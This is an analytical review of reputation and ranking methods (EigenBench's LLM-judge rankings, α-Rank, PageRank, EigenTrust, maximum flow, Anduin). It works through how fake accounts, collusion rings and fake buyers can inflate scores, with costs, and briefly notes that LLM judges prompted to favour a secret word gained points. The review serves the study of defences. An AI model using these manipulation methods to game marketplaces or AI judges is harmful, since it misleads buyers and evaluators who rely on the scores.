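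The first average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros, the average is 0.366, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. Noise probably explains part of this, since each person's list relied on far fewer comparisons than a model's.

A more serious problem is that the comparison has no baseline. The final kindness scores in the table above are only about 0.19 away from equal scores for all eight models, so a judge who saw no difference between the models might have come as close to the human judges as the language models did.

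The second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's choices without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the true order, a Kendall's tau of 0.77. A random ranking would come this close about once in 200,000 tries.

But the ranking succeeds mostly at separating weak models from strong ones. Eleven of the 12 swaps were among the nine best models, where tau is only 0.39. Kimi K2 was third on GPQA but eighth in the EigenBench ranking.

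The GPQA test also provides little evidence of what EigenTrust contributed. The scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so all 15 judges had similar weights. Replacing a plain average over judges with such weights can change a model's score by at most about 4.5% of the largest gap between any two judges' trust in it. Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with random orderings, not with a plain average. The result is therefore good evidence for pooling many judges, but not for giving better models more influence.

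### Are better models better judges?

EigenBench assumes that a model that follows a constitution better is also a better judge of whether others follow it. Chang and colleagues concede that this depends on the constitution. They write that kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech. *Notes on EigenBench*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of excessive compliance. An overly compliant judge might give the answer it thinks the questioner wants, while a sophisticated judge could recognise excessive compliance without being overly compliant itself.

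*PRD* (2023), an earlier method, relies more heavily on the same assumption. It weights each reviewer's votes by the reviewer's own win rate and repeats the calculation, which leaves the weakest reviewers with almost no influence. This does little harm if the weakest models are also the worst judges, but it nearly ignores a good judge that writes badly.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a reliability number for each judge to a Bradley–Terry model, separate from the models' scores, and fits both together. EigenBench's lenses do something similar. A judge that picks winners at random gets a lens close to zero, so its row of T is nearly even and barely affects the ranking. EigenTrust then also weights each judge by how its own answers fared.

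### Do similar models favour each other?

Judges do not see names, but a model may still prefer answers written the way it would write them. Suppose the operator adds A′, a copy of A with the same disposition and lens, to the three-model example. The scores become 0.289 for A and A′ and 0.211 for B and C. A and B were tied before, and now A leads by 55 Elo points, about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT 4.1 on kindness. With a plain average over judges, A would lead by 29 points. EigenTrust nearly doubles the lead because each copy's higher score gives its votes more weight.

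Chang and colleagues tested how scores change when new models join. They started with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 4.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3, then added Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku or both. When both joined, Grok 4 lost 23 points and the other three models' scores changed by at most 10. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 points higher with Haiku in the population than without it, but Haiku scored 7 points lower with Sonnet present. These results don't clearly show that models favour others from the same family, although two related models among six are only a weak test. Models prompted to favour answers containing a secret word gained many more points.

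A model can also vote for itself, since the procedure does not exclude a judge's own answers. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) also allows self-votes, as every model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes its own. An operator could remove self-votes by setting the diagonal of T to zero and rescaling the rows. In the original three-model example, this reverses the earlier order, putting C first with 0.4 and leaving A and B with 0.3 each.

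### Agreement is not correctness

EigenBench is also vulnerable to the problem Aaronson illustrated with a 98% majority. If most models share a mistaken idea of kindness, the models that best express it get the highest scores and the most influence as judges.

The GPQA result comes closest to answering this objection, because agreement there tracked the truth. But on a multiple-choice question, models that know the answer agree, while wrong guesses are spread over three options. Nothing similar favours the right answer when the question is what kindness requires. Even on GPQA, the method cannot distinguish a model that is right when all the others are wrong from one that is wrong.

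Chang and colleagues also had five models each write a constitution from the same ten conservative principles. The scores barely depended on which constitution the judges used, with a largest standard deviation of 16 points, and no model scored higher under the constitution it had written. The choice of scenarios affected the scores more.

| Model | AskReddit | Chatbot prompts | AI dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
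| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1568 | 1543 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1460 | 1538 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1478 | 1403 | 1433 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1559 | 1493 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1448 | 1468 |

Chang and colleagues call these scores relatively consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first every time, but Grok 4 scored 91 points higher on the chatbot prompts than on AskReddit, moving from fourth place to second.

### α-Rank: arrows without endorsements

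Agents that play games against each other can be ranked by their results instead of by opinions. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks game-playing agents by a random walk on a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that a player could gain by switching from A to B.

In the simplest case, m players all use agent A, and one of them switches to B. Players then compare results in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. If B earns Δ more than A when the two meet, the probability that B takes over the whole group is

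(1 − e^(−cΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mcΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is zero. Omidshafiei and colleagues write α for c, but it has nothing to do with the damping factor. It sets how strongly players favour the better agent. An agent's score is the share of time that the group spends using it.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1 and a loss −1, so Δ is 2 when paper challenges rock. With 50 players and c = 0.1, paper replaces rock with probability 0.18, nine times the 1/50 expected by chance. Rock replaces paper with probability about one in 100,000. The walk cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each agent scores one third. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software toolkit that includes α-Rank, points out that an Elo rating cannot represent such cycles.

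For any finite c, even a worse agent has some chance of taking over, so the walk can reach every agent from every other and the scores are unique. PageRank's restart ensures unique scores in the same way. If c is infinite, several groups of agents may each trap the walk, and the scores depend on where it starts. If c is too small, the walk hardly distinguishes good agents from bad. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore raise c step by step until the ranking stops changing.

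At that point, an agent that beats every other agent has nearly all of the score, and agents that the random walk eventually leaves for good get almost nothing. An agent cannot raise another's score by praising it, but it could still do so by losing to it on purpose.

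## Fake identities, collusion and what they cost

In most marketplaces an account costs little or nothing to open, so one owner can run hundreds and have them endorse each other. John Douceur showed in 2002 that a system cannot prevent such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's resources (*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026). Designers therefore try to limit what fake accounts (Sybil identities) can gain, or make that gain expensive.

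### What a closed ring gains

Suppose the members of a group call only each other. Let R be their combined PageRank score and v_S their combined share of the restart. Let F be the score that outsiders direct at them, which is each outside caller's score times the share of its calls that go to the group. Adding up the PageRank equation over the members gives

R = α(R + F) + (1−α)v_S,

because the members pass their whole score to one another. Solving for R gives

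R = v_S + F × α/(1−α).

If the members sent all their calls to outsiders instead, the R on the right would disappear and they would hold αF + (1−α)v_S. For the same F, the closed ring holds 1/(1−α) times as much, or 6.67 times at α = 0.85. This ratio is an upper limit, because some of the reputation an open group passes on usually comes back to it.

The formula accounts for the trust that the pair M and N received in the EigenTrust example, where α was 0.8. With an even restart, 0.4 of the pair's 0.535 came from its share of the restart and 0.135 from C's one good rating. With the restart only at A, the pair's trust was 0.177, all of it from C's rating.

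The random walk gives the same total. A walk that enters the ring never leaves, so R equals the probability that a walk reaches the ring before it stops. The number of accounts in the ring affects R only through their share of the restart.

An attacker usually wants a high rank for one account, and one fake partner is enough to get it. If the two call only each other, a walk that reaches the attacker returns two steps later with probability α². It visits the attacker 1/(1−α²) times on average, which is 3.6 times at α = 0.85, compared with once if it never returned. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) also puts the usual gain at three to four times.

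Extra partners raise the attacker's score only by collecting more of the restart. If the restart is spread evenly over n accounts, each fake that calls only the attacker's main account adds about 0.46/n to that account's score, three times what an account without callers normally gets. If half of all accounts are fakes of this kind, the main account gets at least 23% of the total score from them.

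*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) tested this on EigenTrust in a simulated marketplace. One fake partner measurably raised an attacker's score, and 50 fake partners more than doubled it. The gain stayed below 3.6 times, probably because the attackers also had honest trading partners, who received part of the attackers' score.

### Counting the first visit only

The loop raises an agent's score because PageRank counts every visit. Hopcroft and Sheldon instead score an agent by the probability that a walk reaches it before restarting. An agent's own calls cannot change this probability, because they affect the walk only after it has reached the agent.

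This example uses the three agents from the first worked example, with α = 1/2. C, which ranks last, stops calling A and exchanges calls with a fake account, D. The restart still goes evenly to A, B and C.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank before | 0.385 | 0.359 | 0.256 | |
| PageRank after | 0.238 | 0.286 | 0.317 | 0.159 |
| Probability of a visit before | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.476 | |
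| Probability of a visit after | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.238 |

PageRank moves C from last place to first. Under the other score, C stays at 0.476, which is also the combined PageRank of C and D. In effect, this score already gives each agent what a ring around it could collect, so forming a ring doesn't raise the agent's score.

C still rises to second place, because A and B lose the score that C used to pass on. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that an agent can take away from others only the score it had contributed, and that redirecting its own calls can never move it above an agent with at least twice its score.

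Fake accounts help only through the restart. If they receive a share ρ of it, an attacker's score r can rise to at most

(1−ρ)r + ρ.

If 1% of restarts go to fake identities, a score of 0.05 could rise to 0.0595. The method takes more computation than PageRank because it runs PageRank and then a batch of random walks from every agent.

### Restarting only at trusted nodes

If the restart goes only to trusted nodes, v_S is zero and the ring's total score is F × α/(1−α). A ring that no honest agent has ever called therefore has a score of zero, however many accounts it contains.

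One careless endorsement changes that. Suppose an honest agent with a score of 0.01 sends a tenth of its calls to the ring. Then F is 0.001, and at α = 0.85 the ring holds 0.0057, more than half the endorser's score. The attacker can earn that endorsement by doing honest work on an easy task, much as in cross-skill laundering.

Attackers also target trusted nodes. In Traupman's simulations, fake accounts created by a pre-trusted peer had an average score nine times that of fake accounts created by other attackers.

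This protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they look exactly like new fakes and also start at zero. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that a community where people can easily get new names has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. A system can avoid this by giving each person one free name that they cannot replace, and Friedman and Resnick show how to build such a system with standard cryptography.

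Marketplaces can let newcomers in by other routes, and attackers can use each of them, though doing so takes resources. EigenTrust reserves some downloads for unknown peers. Krishanamachari and Rajesh give every agent a baseline score, equivalent to a share of the restart, and propose letting a new identity's influence grow over several reporting periods unless a deposit or a verified software environment backs it. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a new provider pays a trusted node a fee to get its first incoming arrow. An honest provider pays the fee once, but an attacker pays it for every account that needs its own arrow.

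### Why no symmetric score is safe

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if renaming the agents changes nothing, so a score depends only on an agent's position in the graph. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its ranking by creating fake accounts. (Giving everybody the same score is a trivial exception.)

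In the three-agent network, C ranks last but can tie for first place by copying the network. C opens the accounts A′, B′ and C′ and makes them call one another exactly as A, B and C do. The graph now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give A′ the same score as A, which ranks first. This copying attack works on any graph in which agents have different scores, and no honest agent has to make a mistake.

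PageRank and the first-visit score are both symmetric when the restart is spread evenly across the nodes. The copies then receive half of the restart, so ρ is 1/2.

The argument does not apply to a score computed from one agent's viewpoint, because the score is still computed from the original viewer, not its copy. If the walk restarts only at B, it can never reach A′, and the whole copy scores zero. Traupman argues that EigenTrust is still symmetric because its pre-trusted peers are the same for every query. That seems too strict, since a copy of a pre-trusted peer is not itself pre-trusted, so the copying attack earns nothing. But Traupman's simulations with fake partners show that EigenTrust is not Sybil-proof.

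A method can escape the argument and still be vulnerable. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can also defeat personalised PageRank by adding one fake account and linking it and their own account with very heavy arrows.

### Maximum flow

Cheng and Friedman also found asymmetric functions that are Sybil-proof, including maximum flow. It treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the arrow's weight, and agent i's score for agent j is the most that could flow from i to j.

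A cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate i from j, and the flow from i to j can't exceed the total capacity of any cut. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, two honest agents each extend trust of 10 to an attacker. The attacker creates four fake accounts and gives the pipes among them a capacity of 1,000. Even so, at most 20 can flow from the honest agents into the attacker's region.

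No fake account can therefore score higher than the attacker, but many can score as high. If an honest agent's only link to the attacker has a capacity of 10, a hundred fakes behind the attacker can each have a maximum flow of 10, or 1,000 in total. Stannat and colleagues count this as a successful attack because the accounts' combined score exceeds what the attacker would earn as a single agent. Personalised PageRank instead limits the ring's total score to the chance that a walk reaches it, but lets one account raise its score 3.6-fold.

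Which weakness matters depends on how the score is used. A delegator who picks one agent for a job cares about the highest score, whereas a file-sharing network that serves every account with a decent score can lose something to each fake account. *MeritRank* (2022) found both personalised walks and maximum flow vulnerable under its own definition, so it aims to tolerate fake accounts while limiting their benefit.

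AgentValve uses flow to limit losses directly. A payment goes through only if the unused capacity from buyer to provider covers it. The payment reserves that capacity, good feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the money at risk stayed within the limit, as it must by the cut argument. Approving a common payment on Ethereum cost between 4 and 21 cents, well above the median x402 payment of one cent.

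### Detecting fakes

Some systems try to detect fake accounts directly. SybilGuard and SybilRank run short random walks from honest accounts, assuming that honest accounts link densely to each other and rarely to fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that such methods fail against attacks at the edge of a network, where honest accounts also have few links. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a unique person would be a stronger defense, but it works poorly for AI agents, since one person may have good reasons to run many.

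Xiong and colleagues traced the funding of every wallet that had reviewed an agent under ERC-8004. They looked up the account that first sent the wallet funds, then that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source, including across chains. They did not count smart contracts as funders, because these are often shared infrastructure.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
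|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one such rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 wallets supplied nearly all the feedback. Many flagged groups worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

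The flagged reviewers may include honest users whom one platform funded. Nookplot, which registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, could be such a platform. Some groups may be monitoring services, since many of the labels concern uptime or contract risk. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

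Even so, there is little sign that reviewers had been customers. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came without proof of payment or a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment x402 uses.

The attacks described above are cheap enough to be practical. Copying all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the accounts. That attack would involve thousands of accounts, whereas TrustFlow's tests used at most five. Xiong and colleagues also report that the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of one rating. Past revenue is only a rough guide to what a fraud could earn, but the gap is so large that a better estimate would be unlikely to change the conclusion that these attacks are practical.

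### Anduin: ratings from payments

Anduin bases its ratings on payments, which cost real money when made to strangers. It rates providers separately for each buyer, starting from those the buyer has already paid, called known providers. Other customers of the known providers are co-users, and the providers that co-users pay are candidates. A route runs from the buyer to a known provider, back to a co-user, and on to a candidate. Its three capacities are the amounts the buyer paid the known provider, the co-user paid the known provider, and the co-user paid the candidate.

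Ramji and colleagues define three ratings on these routes. In their example, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid that provider and the candidate $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each.

- Π_flow is the ordinary maximum flow. The buyer's $4 limits it, so the rating is 4.
- Π_sum gives each co-user its own copy of the buyer's $4. The first co-user carries 4 and the second carries 1, for a rating of 5.
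- Π_amp multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who paid both providers and lets them share the result. The capacity becomes 8, and so does the rating.

An attacker can promote its own provider by creating fake buyers to act as co-users. Their payments to that provider cost the attacker only network fees, since it keeps the money. But they must also pay the real buyer's known providers, and the attacker loses that money. Every route from the real buyer to the attacker's provider crosses these payments, so they form a cut. If they total m dollars, the provider's rating is at most m under all three rules, however many fake buyers share the spending. Π_flow also never exceeds the real buyer's own total spending.

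Paying a rival cannot lower its rating, because extra capacity never reduces a flow. This prevents the dilution attack that works against TraceRank.

### Accuracy and attack cost

The test used payments from the 90 days up to 21 June 2026 to try to predict each buyer's next new provider. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers could serve as test cases, because few bought anything in the following 30 days and even fewer paid an established provider for the first time. Each test case had about 381 candidate providers on average.

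Ramji and colleagues then computed the cheapest way for an attacker to reach a given rank in all 813 buyers' lists, with a fee of 1.7 cents per payment. For the three flow ratings, the table uses the same payment weights for accuracy and attack costs.

| Rating | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
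| Co-users' spending at the provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Π_flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Π_sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Π_amp | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Π_amp costs 23 times as much to manipulate as collaborative filtering and is about as accurate. Its headline accuracy of 23.6% comes from a different setting, which weights payments by their logarithm. In that setting, it beats collaborative filtering by about three buyers out of 813. That setting would be cheaper to attack, because an attacker could spread its spending over many fake buyers, and the logarithm would barely shrink their small totals.

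Π_flow is the strictest rule and a poor predictor, because 78% of buyers had several candidates tied at the cap. The high cost of topping the usage ranking reflects one dominant provider. (Ramji and colleagues define usage as the number of distinct customers, but $217,539 pays for 12.8 million fees, far more than there were buyers, so the ranking probably counted payments.)

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the period, or about $10 per buyer, against 44 cents per buyer for collaborative filtering. But spending was very uneven, and the largest buyer had spent $12,612. Reaching first place in that buyer's list costs $291 under Π_amp, or 2.3% of its spending, against $1.86 under collaborative filtering. An attacker that won even a small part of that buyer's future spending could recover the $291. If the buyer chooses among its top ten candidates instead of always taking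 the first, the attack costs even less.

### Where the spending bound stops

The bound counts money paid to known providers as lost. But the attacker receives the services it pays for and may be able to use or resell them, so the true cost could be lower.

More importantly, the bound assumes that all the buyer's known providers are honest. If the attacker runs one of them and the buyer has paid it $4, each fake buyer can pay $4 to that provider and $4 to the promoted provider, and both payments return to the attacker. Under Π_sum this adds 4 to the rating for 3.4 cents in fees, so a hundred fake buyers add 400 for $3.40. Π_flow still limits the combined contribution of all routes through that provider to $4. If the buyer had paid the dishonest provider only one cent, each fake buyer would add only 0.01 to the rating for the same fees, so the attacker first has to make a larger sale to the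 buyer.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the promoted provider. If one has, Π_amp loses its protection, because fake buyers can increase the capacity that flows through that real customer. For example, if a buyer has paid a known provider $1, and one genuine customer has paid $100 each to that provider and the promoted one, the promoted provider's rating for the buyer is 1. If 99 fake buyers then pay each of the two providers one cent, the number of co-users rises to 100, the buyer's $1 becomes a capacity of $100, and the rating rises to 100. The attacker has spent about $4.40, with about $3.40 going to fees and the rest to the known provider. Under Π_sum the same attack would add less than one dollar to the rating. Π_sum predicted slightly fewer purchases than Π_amp but is safer for rating providers that already have customers.

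Anduin has the newcomer problem for both buyers and providers. A buyer that has made no payments has no known providers and gets no ratings, and a new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which brings back trusted nodes.

### The missing comparison with PageRank

Ramji and colleagues' figures show that capping flow makes manipulation much more expensive than counting co-users does, on the same payments and with almost the same accuracy. They did not test PageRank, EigenTrust or any other random-walk score, so their figures cannot show that flow is better than propagation.

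Attacking a personalised random walk on the same graph would also cost money. The walk would follow Anduin's routes, from the buyer to a known provider, back to one of its customers, and on to another provider. The probability of moving from the known provider to each customer would be proportional to what that customer had paid it. If honest customers have paid the provider $990 and fake ones have paid $10, 1% of the walks go to the fakes, however many there are. Under Anduin, the same $10 buys up to 10 points of rating, however much the provider has earned. An attack might therefore cost more under the walk than under Anduin where the buyer uses popular providers, and less where it uses small ones. The payment data that Ramji and colleagues assembled would be enough to test this.
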